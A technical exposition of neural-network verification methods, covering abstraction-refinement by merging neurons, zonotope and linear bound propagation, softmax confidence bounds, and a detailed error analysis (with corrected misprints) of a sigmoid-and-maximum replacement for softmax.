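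A known lower limit on the inputs allows a simple repair. For x ≥ −1, let u = x + 1, which is never negative. The two neurons become ReLU(1 − u) and ReLU(2 − 2u). Liu and colleagues' rule also takes the larger bias, so the merged network computes 4·ReLU(2 − u). At x = −1 this is 8, which is above 5.

The construction handles properties that set an upper limit on a single output, but Elboher and colleagues show that adding a few neurons can bring other properties into this form. To check whether z₂ or z₃ exceeds z₁, a user can append neurons that compute ReLU(z₂ − z₁) + ReLU(z₃ − z₁). This sum is positive exactly when at least one of the two logits exceeds z₁, so robustness becomes the requirement that the sum is at most 0. The sum is also 0 when z₁ ties for the largest logit, so this version does not count ties as violations.

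Merging is imprecise when the incoming weights are far apart. In an example from Liu and colleagues, it raises an output from 5 to 15. Their alternative freezes a neuron at its largest possible value and adds the resulting constant to the next layer's biases, which raises the same output only to 7. In the network above, freezing ReLU(x) at 1 gives 3 + 2x. This never exceeds 5, so it proves the "at most 6" requirement that merging could not prove. Merging is closer for small inputs. At x = 0.1, the original output is 0.5, the merged one 0.8 and the frozen one 3.2.

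Freezing keeps only the upper end of the set [2x, 2x + 3]. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) keeps both ends. It removes several neurons at once and adds the range of their joint contribution to the next layer's bias. The method is sound, but the worked example contains two slips. The removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, and the remaining two have ranges [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2] and outgoing weights −5 and 1, so the output lies in [−0.25, 0.65]. The paper gives [−0.05, 0.45] because it does not swap the ends of [0.18, 0.22] when multiplying by −5.

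The paper then uses this output range as the bias range in a query for Marabou, but the bias range should be [−0.55, −0.45]. The difference matters for soundness. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original output is 0.2. If the two remaining neurons have the values 0.2 and 1.7, the midpoints of their ranges, the correct bias range allows outputs from 0.15 to 0.25. The printed bias range allows outputs from 0.65 to 1.15, which excludes the original output. Elboher and colleagues had not yet implemented the method, so the errors affected no experimental results.

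### Refining the replacement

A spurious counterexample shows that f̂ is too coarse for the requirement, and the usual response is a loop:

1. Build a small f̂ and run the verifier on it.
2. If f̂ has no violation, return "safe".
3. Otherwise, run f on the counterexample. If f violates the requirement too, return the counterexample.
4. If not, make f̂ more precise and start again.

For merged networks, the last step splits a merged neuron. In the two-neuron example, a single split restores f, and the verifier can prove "at most 6". In larger networks, a split usually leaves other neurons merged, so the output is between those of the original and fully merged networks. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) gives an example of a network whose output for one input is −6. Merging two pairs of neurons raises the output to 6, and then splitting one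 pair lowers it to 1.

The counterexample can help choose which neuron to split off. In an example from 2019, three neurons with weights 1, 4 and 2 on their first input merge into one with weight 4. At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. For each original neuron, the method multiplies the change in weight by the change in value, which gives 3 · 3 = 9, 0 · 0 = 0 and 2 · 2 = 4. It splits off the first neuron because its product is the largest.

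The loop must end, because there are only finitely many merges to undo and f itself has no spurious counterexamples. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) states the general result that the procedure is sound and complete if the underlying verifier is sound and complete and refinement reaches the original network after finitely many steps.

Every intermediate network must still over-approximate f. Elboher and colleagues ensure this by recording which original neurons belong to each merged one and recomputing the weights from the original network after a split. Liu and colleagues combine merging with freezing and warn that undoing these steps in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer over-approximates f. Their tool tracks the dependencies between steps and restricts the order in which they can be undone.

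Starting again after each split wastes work, so the 2022 method reuses earlier results. Suppose the verifier has found no violation of an upper limit in the merged network when a certain merged neuron is on. After splitting that neuron, the verifier can skip every case in which both of the separated neurons are on. The merged neuron would also have been on in those cases, and the merged network's output would have been at least as high, so the verifier would already have found any violation.

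The 2019 experiments on the ACAS Xu networks show that merging can save a lot of time but does not always help. With a limit of 20 hours per query, Marabou solved 58 of 90 queries with merging and 35 without it. On 900 robustness queries, it solved fewer with merging (805) than without (893), but on the 805 that both versions solved, merging cut the median time from 15.07 to 0.026 seconds. In the set of 90, the networks used to settle the queries had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310, because the preparatory splitting had enlarged them, so network size alone does not explain the gains. Liu and colleagues report that their tool is 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the 2019 one.

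Leading complete verifiers mostly keep the network's structure and refine the bounds on its values, splitting a query into cases when the bounds are too loose. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) contrasts this approach with merging, which changes the network's structure. Its method uses the spurious counterexample to find where the bounds are least accurate and splits there, which reduced the number of cases and the running time on image classifiers.

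## From a range of inputs to a range of confidences

Verifiers that keep the network's structure start from the box of permitted inputs and work layer by layer, computing a set that contains every value each layer's neurons can take. The final layer's set bounds the logits, and softmax turns these into bounds on the confidence.

For inputs between 0 and 1, the two-input network from the first section has the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose true range is [0, 2]. If this output is the logit gap z₁ − z₂ of a two-class model, class 2 never beats class 1, and the confidence, 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), ranges from 0.5 to 0.881. The requirement "confidence never exceeds 0.9" is therefore true. To prove it, a verifier has to show that the gap never exceeds ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.197.

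### Carrying the box through the layers

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, keeps a separate range for each neuron. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper end of every range with a positive weight and the lower end of every range with a negative weight. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2] and x₁ − x₂ in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs the ranges are [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the gap lies in [0, 3] and the confidence is at most 0.953. No input produces a gap of 3, because x₁ + x₂ = 2 requires x₂ = 1, while x₁ − x₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 0.

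A zonotope preserves such dependencies. It expresses every value as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables η₁, η₂, …, which all neurons share and which each range over [−1, 1]. The inputs become

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5η₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5η₂

Weights and biases cause no loss of precision, since the verifier can apply the same arithmetic to these expressions:

x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂

x₁ − x₂ = 0.5η₁ − 0.5η₂

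The range of an expression is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute weights, which again gives [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. For a ReLU whose input v has the range [l, u], there are three cases:

- Always off (u ≤ 0): the output is 0.
- Always on (l ≥ 0): the output is v.
- Undecided (l < 0 < u): the output is λv + μ + μη, where η is a new variable, λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The first two cases are exact. In the undecided case, the rule encloses the graph of the ReLU in a band of slope λ. The upper edge, λv + 2μ, is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower edge, λv, touches the graph at 0. The new variable η covers the space between the edges.

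Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, derived this rule by minimizing the band's area. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound band if the band is thick enough. The area shrinks as the slope rises to u/(u − l), then grows.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so its ReLU is always on. The ReLU of x₁ − x₂ is undecided, with l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4. Its output becomes

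0.25 + 0.25η₁ − 0.25η₂ + 0.25η₃

Adding 1 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂ gives the gap:

1.25 + 0.75η₁ + 0.25η₂ + 0.25η₃

Its range is [0, 2.5], as with the thinner band in the first section. The thicker band of Athavale and colleagues uses 0.5 instead of 0.25 for both the centre and the weight of η₃. Here it is no better than plain intervals. With the standard rule, the upper bound on the confidence is 0.924, so the requirement remains unproved.

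A larger tolerance ε leaves more neurons undecided, and each undecided neuron adds a variable, which slows the analysis. It still scales well. Singh and colleagues' tool, DeepZ, verified 97% of its robustness queries on a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons and ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. This classifier's training method was meant to make certification easier.

### Why the final range contains every output

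The soundness proof shows by induction over the layers that, for every input in the box, some values of the variables make the zonotope's expressions equal to the true values of all neurons in the current layer. The variables that describe the input, here η₁ and η₂, must have the values that encode that input.

The claim holds at the input layer because the expressions describe exactly the input box. An affine step preserves it by applying the same arithmetic to the true values and the expressions. At an undecided ReLU, the true output lies inside the band, so some value of the new variable between −1 and 1 produces it. Each undecided neuron has its own new variable, so the values chosen for different neurons never conflict. The claim therefore holds at the next layer and, by repeating the argument, at the logits.

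*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves soundness in this form. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses a simpler induction about sets: if an enclosure contains all true values before a step, its image contains all those after it. That is enough to bound an output, but the form with variables also links each output to the input that produced it, which matters later for zonotopes that describe pairs of inputs.

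### Linear bounds and splitting

Most leading verifiers use linear bound propagation instead of zonotopes. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced the best-known version, CROWN. It bounds each activation function with two lines that need not be parallel. For an undecided ReLU, the upper line is the same as in the zonotope rule, and the lower line can be αv for any α from 0 to 1.

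CROWN then works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs remain. In the example this gives

gap ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5

The right-hand side is at most 2.5, the same bound as before. The soundness proof is again by induction. Replacing a neuron by its upper line where its coefficient is positive, or by its lower line where its coefficient is negative, never lowers the expression.

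A popular refinement, α-CROWN, uses gradient descent to find the α values that give the tightest bounds. Every value from 0 to 1 is sound, so the search can stop at any time. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that α affects an upper bound on the output only through neurons with a negative coefficient. The undecided neuron in the example has coefficient 1, so no choice of α lowers the bound of 2.5.

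Splitting the neuron into its two cases does lower it:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ and the gap is 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the neuron outputs 0 and the gap is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

The confidence is therefore at most 0.881 in both cases, which proves the requirement. The verifier computed the two ranges without using the conditions on x₁ − x₂. Ignoring them is sound because it only adds inputs to each case.

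A verifier can also split the input box. Halving the range of x₁ lowers the zonotope's bound on the gap from 2.5 to 2.333 in the half next to 1. A second halving lowers it to 2.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.9002, still slightly too high. A third lowers it to 2.111, which completes the proof. Splitting the neuron is better here because it removes the only source of error, but splitting k neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases.

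Any split is sound as long as the cases together cover everything in the original query. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) apply this to attacks that may change a few pixels by any amount. They split cases by which pixels may change, and prove that each group of smaller cases covers exactly the larger case it replaces.

### From logit gaps to confidence

With more than two classes, write gⱼ = z₁ − zⱼ for the gap between class 1 and class j. The second form of softmax from the first section then reads

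softmax(z)₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−g₂) + … + exp(−gₙ))

The score rises whenever a gap widens, so Wei and colleagues get a lower bound on the score by inserting the lower bounds of all gaps, and an upper bound by inserting the upper bounds.

For three classes with g₂ in [1.5, 3] and g₃ in [2, 4], the calculation is:

- Lower bound: 1/(1 + exp(−1.5) + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.736
- Upper bound: 1/(1 + exp(−3) + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.936

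Both gaps are always positive, so class 1 always has the highest score and these are also bounds on the confidence. If other classes can have the highest score, the verifier computes bounds for every class. The largest upper bound is then an upper bound on the confidence, and the largest lower bound is a lower bound on it.

These are the best bounds that follow from the gap ranges alone, but the network may not reach them. A confidence of 0.936 requires both gaps to peak at the same input. If they never do, the true maximum is lower, and splitting the input box can bring the bound closer to it.

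It is important to bound the gaps directly instead of subtracting separate logit bounds. Suppose that the two-class model computes its logits as

z₁ = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The gap is the same as before, so its true range is still [0, 2]. The exact range of z₁ is [0, 4] and that of z₂ is [0, 2]. Subtracting these ranges gives a gap between −2 and 4, which allows either class to win and a confidence of up to 0.982. Even exact bounds on the separate logits therefore give a wider range for the gap than the zonotope's [0, 2.5]. The range is too wide because the subtraction allows ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to take different values in z₁ and z₂.

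With a zonotope, the verifier subtracts the two expressions before it computes a range, so the shared terms cancel. With linear bounds, it can add the subtraction to the network as an affine layer, as LeCates and Wu do. This layer introduces no error of its own. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same idea inside transformers, where softmax turns scores into attention weights. It represents each difference between two scores as a single object, which gives tighter bounds on the weights. It can prove which weight is largest from the score differences alone, without bounding the softmax.

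### Certified ceilings on confidence

If an upper bound shows that the confidence is at most κ throughout a box of inputs, no x in that box meets the premise of the asymmetric or the symmetric property, so the verifier does not need to compare the box with other inputs.

Upper bounds of this kind were first used for out-of-distribution detection. Classifiers are often highly confident about images that belong to none of their classes, and small perturbations can make this worse. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained networks to have provably low confidence around such images. They ran interval bound propagation up to the last hidden layer, then bounded the logit gaps directly, using the differences between the rows of the last weight matrix. To bound the confidence, they took the maximum over the classes of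 the upper bound described above.

During training, they minimised a simpler but looser ceiling, because the tight one caused numerical problems. If no gap between any two of the n classes exceeds G, the confidence is at most exp(G)/n. With ten classes and G = 0.5, it is at most 0.165. One of their networks, trained on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection, provably stays below 22.7% confidence for every image within 0.01 of a certain picture of a chimpanzee. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

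They also measured how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, using the AUC, the probability that a random familiar image receives a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. The guaranteed AUC uses, for each unfamiliar image, the upper bound on confidence over its whole neighbourhood. A network for house numbers reached a guaranteed AUC of at least 97.3% on all four main test collections of unfamiliar images, with an accuracy of 96.3%.

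The results for CIFAR-10 are weaker. The network that Bitterwolf and colleagues considered the best compromise had an accuracy of 90.1%, but its guaranteed AUC against the similar images of CIFAR-100 was only 42.3%. This guarantee is below the 50% expected from guessing, although an ordinary network's AUC fell to 13.0% under an actual attack.

All networks trained without these bounds had a guaranteed AUC of 0, including one that resisted attacks well. Interval bounds were too loose to prove anything useful about them, so a verifier for existing networks needs a more precise method or a lot of splitting. A follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), obtained certified ceilings with almost no loss of accuracy and prevented the overconfidence that ReLU networks show far from their training data.

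### When ranges are not enough

Fixed lower and upper bounds on softmax scores work well if the score is the network's final output, but they are often too coarse if a later computation uses it.

One such case is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several networks. Suppose that two networks with two classes receive the same input x between −2 and 2, and that their logit gaps are x and −x. Their scores for class 1 add up to 1, so the average is always 0.5. But each score can reach 0.881 separately, so the ranges alone only give an upper bound of 0.881 on the average. Attention layers cause the same problem, because later layers combine many softmax outputs that depend on the same input.

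For these cases, Wei and colleagues bound the score by functions of the logits instead of constants. The lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds concave, so the region between them is convex, and an optimiser can reliably find the worst case in it. Let S = 1 + exp(−g₂) + … + exp(−gₙ), so the score is 1/S, and let p₋ and p₊ be the score's constant lower and upper bounds.

Earlier work on transformers used linear bounds. It replaced the exponentials and the reciprocal 1/S with straight lines, then combined the results. Errors accumulated because every step introduced a new approximation.

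The exponential-reciprocal bounds use the same two steps but keep a function unchanged where its curvature already has the right direction. For the lower bound, they replace each exponential in S with its chord, the straight line between the ends of its range, and then take the exact reciprocal. The upper bound keeps the exponentials and replaces the reciprocal with its chord:

p₊ + p₋ − p₊p₋S

The log-sum-exp bounds start from a different decomposition, in which the score is exp(−ln S). The upper bound replaces the outer exponential with its chord:

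p₋ + (p₊ − p₋) · (−ln S − ln p₋) / (ln p₊ − ln p₋)

With two classes, the lower bound interpolates the logarithm of the score between the ends of the gap's range. At the midpoint of the range, the bound equals √(p₋p₊). With more classes, Wei and colleagues give two versions. One divides exp(z₁) by the sum of the chords of all n exponentials, and the other first subtracts the logit that is likely to be the largest.

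The table compares the bounds for a two-class score when the gap ranges from −2 to 2. It shows their values at a gap of 0, where the true score is 0.5.

| Type of bound | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The upper bounds in the table also apply to the average in the ensemble example, because the average of the two concave bounds is largest at x = 0, where both have the value shown. The log-sum-exp bound reduces the upper limit on the ensemble's average from 0.881 to 0.665, while the linear bound is worse than the constant one. Wei and colleagues also found this weakness in tests on random logits, where the linear upper bound's average error for classes with low scores was at least ten times that of the constant bound.

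The exponential-reciprocal bounds are provably always at least as tight as the linear ones. The log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal upper bound. The same comparison for the lower bounds is proved only for two classes, and there are exceptions with more classes.

Wei and colleagues bounded the worst average loss of five-network ensembles on 100 test images, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's score. For handwritten digits and perturbations of 3/256, the linear bounds gave 0.442 and the log-sum-exp bounds 0.420. For CIFAR-10, combining the log-sum-exp upper bound with the exponential-reciprocal lower bound gave the best result, 2.433, compared with 2.474 for log-sum-exp alone and 2.569 for linear. These gains are modest, and the curved bounds took about five to eight times as long as the linear ones with a general-purpose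 optimiser.

The gains were much larger for digit classifiers with attention layers. CROWN needs linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues used planes tangent to the curved bounds. Such a plane is sound because it never rises above a convex function or falls below a concave one. This method also needs only one linear approximation instead of one at each step. For a medium-sized network and perturbations of 5/256, the share of certified images rose from 30.0% with the older linear bounds to 71.6% with the best new ones. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the improvement never exceeded about 2.5 percentage points.

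Softmax is only one source of error in a transformer. Attention also multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tightens the bounds on these products. In a small comparison on a three-layer film-review model, combining this method with the log-sum-exp bounds gave a larger improvement than using either alone.

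If only the separate range of each score is given, a verifier can compute the best possible bound exactly. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) consider a weighted sum of softmax outputs, such as an attention layer's contribution to a logit gap. When all scores but one are fixed, the sum is monotonic in the remaining score. The sum therefore reaches its minimum with each score at either the lower or upper end of its range, which leaves 2ⁿ combinations for n scores.

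Sorting the scores by their weights in the sum reduces this to n + 1 candidates. Each candidate sets the scores with the smallest weights to their upper ends and the rest to their lower ends. With three scores between 0 and 1 and weights 1, 2 and 3, the four candidates give 2, 1.636, 1.733 and 2, so the exact minimum is 1.636. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the method gives the constant lower bound of Wei and colleagues, which is computed from separate logit ranges.

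On a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the exact method certified 77.8% of images for perturbations of 0.03, compared with 20.3% for standard CROWN. With all ten digits, it certified only 1.2% for perturbations of the same size. The method is exact for independent score ranges, but it loses the dependencies between scores, and in the ensemble example it could not improve on 0.881. For full transformer blocks, Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore also run standard CROWN and keep the better of the two bounds, which is sound because both are.

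Xie and Alanwar published a softmax enclosure in November 2026 that preserves more of these dependencies. They use polynomial zonotopes, in which the shared variables can appear in products and powers. For three classes, they write the score of class 1 as

σ(−(d₂ + softplus(d₃ − d₂)))

where dⱼ = zⱼ − z₁, σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)) is the sigmoid and softplus(v) = ln(1 + exp(v)). The logit differences are exact. Each of the two curved functions becomes a polynomial plus a proven error bound, so the induction over steps still applies. The scores remain expressions in the same variables, and subtracting one from another preserves their dependencies.

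In one test, the logits were centred at 1.5, 0 and −1, and each could vary independently by up to r. The new enclosure proved that class 1 has the highest score for r up to 0.654 at best, compared with 0.456 for interval arithmetic. The true limit is 0.75, which can be found by comparing the logits directly, without softmax. The test therefore measures the enclosure's precision but does not show a need for it. The enclosure is more useful when later computations depend on the scores, as in controllers that use softmax to blend control modes.

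## Replacing softmax with a sigmoid and a maximum

A verifier can use the bounds described so far only if it handles softmax. Marabou does not, so in 2024 Athavale and colleagues built a piecewise linear network f̂ for Marabou to analyze in place of f. This network copies f up to the logits, then computes each class's score from one maximum and one sigmoid, which it approximates with straight segments.

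### One rival instead of many

With two classes, softmax is already a sigmoid. The score of class 1 is σ(z₁ − z₂), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). The same form works for more classes if a single number takes the place of all the rivals of class i. That number is the log-sum-exp of the other logits:

LSEᵢ = ln(sum of exp(zⱼ) over all j ≠ i)

Since exp(LSEᵢ) is the sum of the rivals' exponentials, dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by exp(zᵢ) gives

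softmax(z)ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(LSEᵢ − zᵢ)) = σ(zᵢ − LSEᵢ)

The formula is still exact. For the logits (2, 0.5, 0), LSE₁ = ln(1.649 + 1) ≈ 0.974, so the confidence is σ(2 − 0.974) ≈ 0.736, the same value as in the first section.

LSEᵢ still contains exponentials and a logarithm, which Marabou cannot process. Let M be the largest of the other logits. The sum inside the logarithm includes exp(M), so it is at least exp(M). It has n − 1 terms and none is larger than exp(M), so it is at most (n − 1)·exp(M). Taking logarithms gives

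M ≤ LSEᵢ ≤ M + ln(n − 1)

A larger LSEᵢ means stronger rivals and a lower score, so the upper bound on LSEᵢ produces the lower bound on the score. With g = zᵢ − M,

σ(g − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax(z)ᵢ ≤ σ(g)

In the example, g = 1.5 and ln(n − 1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The lower bound is σ(0.807) ≈ 0.691 and the upper bound is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.818. The true value, 0.736, lies between them.

These are the best bounds that depend on g alone. The lower bound is exact when all rivals tie, as with the logits (2, 0.5, 0.5), whose confidence is 0.691. The confidence approaches the upper bound when all rivals but one have much lower logits, as with (2, 0.5, −10), whose confidence rounds to 0.818. Afzal and colleagues derive the same bounds without a logarithm. They get the lower bound by replacing every rival's exponential in the softmax denominator with the largest of them, and the upper bound by deleting all the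 rivals' exponentials except the largest.

### The sign of ln(n − 1)

The 2024 paper gives the lower bound as σ(g + ln(n − 1)) and repeats the error in the definition of f̂. The plus sign should be a minus. For example, with three equal logits, each class has a true score of 1/3 and g = 0. The printed formula gives σ(ln 2) = 2/3, while the corrected one gives σ(−ln 2) = 1/3, which is exact.

When n ≥ 3, the printed expression is greater than the true score for every input, so it is not a lower bound. The true score is at most σ(g), and adding ln(n − 1) to g increases the sigmoid. With two classes, ln(n − 1) = 0, so the sign of that term makes no difference.

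This is almost certainly a misprint. The error derivation in the paper's appendix has the factor (n − 1)·exp(−g) + 1 in a denominator, which comes from the bound with the minus sign, 1/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−g)). Afzal and colleagues print the 2024 bound with "− log" in an appendix comparing the two methods and expand it to the same fraction, without mentioning the change.

A user who copied the printed formula could obtain false certificates. Suppose a network's confidence must always be at least 0.6. At three equal logits, f̂ would give a confidence of about 0.67, so the verifier would accept an input whose true confidence is 0.33.

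The paper describes its implementation differently again. For each class, the tool finds the largest other logit, subtracts it from the class's logit and applies the linearised sigmoid. The description does not include ln(n − 1). If the code works this way, it approximates the upper bound σ(g) and tends to overestimate confidence when there are three or more classes. This error is safe for a two-safety property, because confidence occurs only in the premise. The premise would then need to be shifted only by the sigmoid's approximation error, instead of by the much larger b derived below. The rest of this section uses the definition with the corrected sign, since the paper's theorems are about that version.

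### Straight segments for the sigmoid

The sigmoid is still curved. Athavale and colleagues replace it with a piecewise linear function σ̂ that stays within a chosen error δ:

|σ̂(v) − σ(v)| ≤ δ for every v

They find the segments with the Remez exchange algorithm, a 1934 method for minimizing an approximation's largest error. For a single straight line, the algorithm starts from three trial points and solves for the line whose errors at those points are equal in size and alternate in sign. It then finds the point where the line's error is largest, moves a trial point there and solves again. When no point has a larger error than the trial points, the line is the best possible.

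For example, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.731 between v = 0 and v = 1. The best line over this interval is about 0.5035 + 0.2311v, which is 0.0035 too high at both ends and 0.0035 too low near v = 0.565. A single segment is therefore enough for this interval if δ is 0.005.

A user can easily confirm δ without relying on the algorithm that produced the segments. The error on a segment is largest either at one of its ends or where the sigmoid has the same slope as the line. The sigmoid's slope is σ(v)·(1 − σ(v)), so the points of equal slope can be found by solving a quadratic equation in σ(v).

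The segments only have to cover a limited range, because the constant 0 is accurate enough below the point where σ(v) = δ, and the constant 1 is accurate enough above the point where σ(v) = 1 − δ. These points are at ±ln((1 − δ)/δ), which is ±5.293 for δ = 0.005. The paper prints the inverse of the sigmoid as log(y)/(1 − y) instead of log(y/(1 − y)), and its numerical example uses the misprinted formula, giving a range of ±7.423 instead of ±7.418 for δ = 0.0006. The error is harmless because it makes the range slightly too wide.

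With δ set to 0.005, the tool uses 35 segments. Even 35 segments of equal length would keep the error below 0.0006 over this range, so the true error may be well under 0.005. Overstating δ is sound, but it makes the error bound larger than necessary. Using more segments than δ requires also gives the solver more pieces to process.

### Where the 2δ comes from

The replacement must never overestimate a score, but σ̂ can be too high by δ. The definition of f̂ therefore subtracts δ:

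f̂(x)ᵢ = σ̂(g − ln(n − 1)) − δ

Subtracting δ guarantees that f̂(x)ᵢ is at most the exact lower bound σ(g − ln(n − 1)), and so at most the true score. If σ̂ is already too low by δ, the subtraction puts f̂(x)ᵢ 2δ below that bound. For the logits (2, 0.5, 0) and δ = 0.005, f̂ gives class 1 a score between 0.681 and 0.691.

The scores of f̂ no longer sum to 1. Even with an exact sigmoid, the three scores in this example would be 0.691, 0.100 and 0.063, which add up to 0.855. The scores do not need to be probabilities, since the method uses only the largest score and its class.

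Two-class networks have no log-sum-exp error, but the 2δ error remains. The appendix of the 2024 paper states this, but its discussion of the experiments gives the error for these networks as zero. With δ = 0.005, the error is up to 0.01. If the tool proves a property of f̂ at a threshold of 0.75, as in the German credit experiment, the certificate for f holds only from 0.76.

### The worst-case error

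The distance between a true score and the score that f̂ assigns has two parts. One is the 2δ from the segments. The other is the distance between the two sigmoid bounds, because the true score can be close to the upper bound while f̂ follows the lower one. Writing m = exp(−g), this distance is

1/(1 + m) − 1/(1 + (n − 1)m) = (n − 2)m / ((1 + m)(1 + (n − 1)m))

Athavale and colleagues find the maximum by setting the derivative to zero. A shorter way is to divide the numerator and denominator by m, which turns the expression into

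(n − 2) / (1/m + n + (n − 1)m)

The product of 1/m and (n − 1)m is always n − 1, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at m = 1/√(n − 1), where the denominator is n + 2√(n − 1) = (√(n − 1) + 1)². The complete error bound is therefore

b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

Since n − 2 = (√(n − 1) − 1)(√(n − 1) + 1), the first term simplifies to

(√(n − 1) − 1) / (√(n − 1) + 1)

The theorem states the bound only for the class with the largest logit, where m is at most 1. But the expression reaches its maximum at the same point when m can take any positive value, so b bounds the error of every class's score.

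One step of the published proof needs a small repair. It equates the distance from f̂ to an approximated upper bound, σ̂(g) + δ, with 2δ plus the distance between the exact sigmoid bounds. Both f̂ and σ̂(g) + δ contain an approximated sigmoid, so the distance between them can exceed the exact distance by up to 4δ. The theorem is still correct because it concerns the true score, which never exceeds the exact σ(g), and f̂ is at most 2δ below the exact lower bound.

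The table gives the first term of b, together with the gap at which the worst case occurs and the two sigmoid bounds there.

| Classes n | Worst gap g | Lower bound | Upper bound | First term of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | equal to upper | equal to lower | 0 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.172 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 0.268 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 1.099 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.5 |
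| 100 | 2.298 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.817 |
| 1000 | 3.453 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 0.939 |

With ten classes and a gap of 1.099 between the top class and its strongest rival, the confidence is 0.25 if all nine rivals tie and almost 0.75 if the other eight score far below the strongest. The gap is the same in both cases, and f̂ has to treat both as nine-way ties.

For three classes and δ = 0.005, b is about 0.182. The 2024 paper uses 0.171 for its COMPAS network, which leaves out the 2δ term. To certify this network at 0.999, the tool would have to prove the property of f̂ at 0.817, not at the paper's 0.828.

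### What one number costs at high confidence

The soundness theorem lowers every threshold by b. But the worst case occurs where the two sigmoid bounds lie on either side of 1/2, and users mostly want certificates for thresholds well above 1/2. As the gap grows, both bounds approach 1, so the distance between them shrinks toward 0. With five classes, the distance is 0.333 at a gap of 0.693, 0.119 at a gap of 3 and 0.020 at a gap of 5.

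The shift that a given threshold really needs follows from the same bounds. If f has a confidence above κ, then σ(g) > κ, so exp(−g) is below (1 − κ)/κ. The lower bound is then above

κ / (κ + (n − 1)(1 − κ))

and f̂ is at most 2δ below that. The next table compares the two ways of choosing the threshold for f̂, for five classes and δ = 0.005.

| Threshold κ for f | Threshold for f̂ after subtracting b | Threshold for f̂ that suffices |
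|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.358 |
| 0.8 | 0.457 | 0.490 |
| 0.9 | 0.557 | 0.682 |
| 0.99 | 0.647 | 0.951 |
| 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.7, subtracting b has almost no downside. At 0.99, subtracting it means the verifier must examine every input to which f̂ gives more than 0.647. A single pair of inputs can then block a certificate for 0.99, even if the true confidence of the more confident input is only 0.66. Teuber and colleagues criticize the 2024 method for this. Their own approximation takes κ into account, and its error falls to 0 as κ approaches 1.

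The "safe" verdict for COMPAS must have come from a query with a higher threshold than the 0.828 implied by the paper's explanation. With three classes, a proof about f̂ at 0.828 would cover every input to which f gives a confidence above about 0.912, which is much stronger than the reported certificate for 0.999. The reported counterexample rules out such a proof for this network. Its true confidence is 0.969, so f̂ gives it at least 0.93. Because σ̂ rises with the gap, f̂ also keeps the classes of both inputs, so the pair violates the property at 0.828.

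### Why the method stops at about five classes

Athavale and colleagues limit their method to networks with two to five outputs because the error grows with the number of classes. They do not derive the cutoff, but it has to be low because the soundness theorem also assumes that the confidence of f̂ exceeds 1/2. This requires κ − b to be at least 1/2, so the lowest threshold that the theorem can certify is 1/2 + b. With δ = 0.005, this is 0.682 for three classes, 0.778 for four and 0.843 for five. For ten classes it is 1.01, which no confidence can reach, so the theorem cannot certify a ten-class image classifier, however robust the network is.

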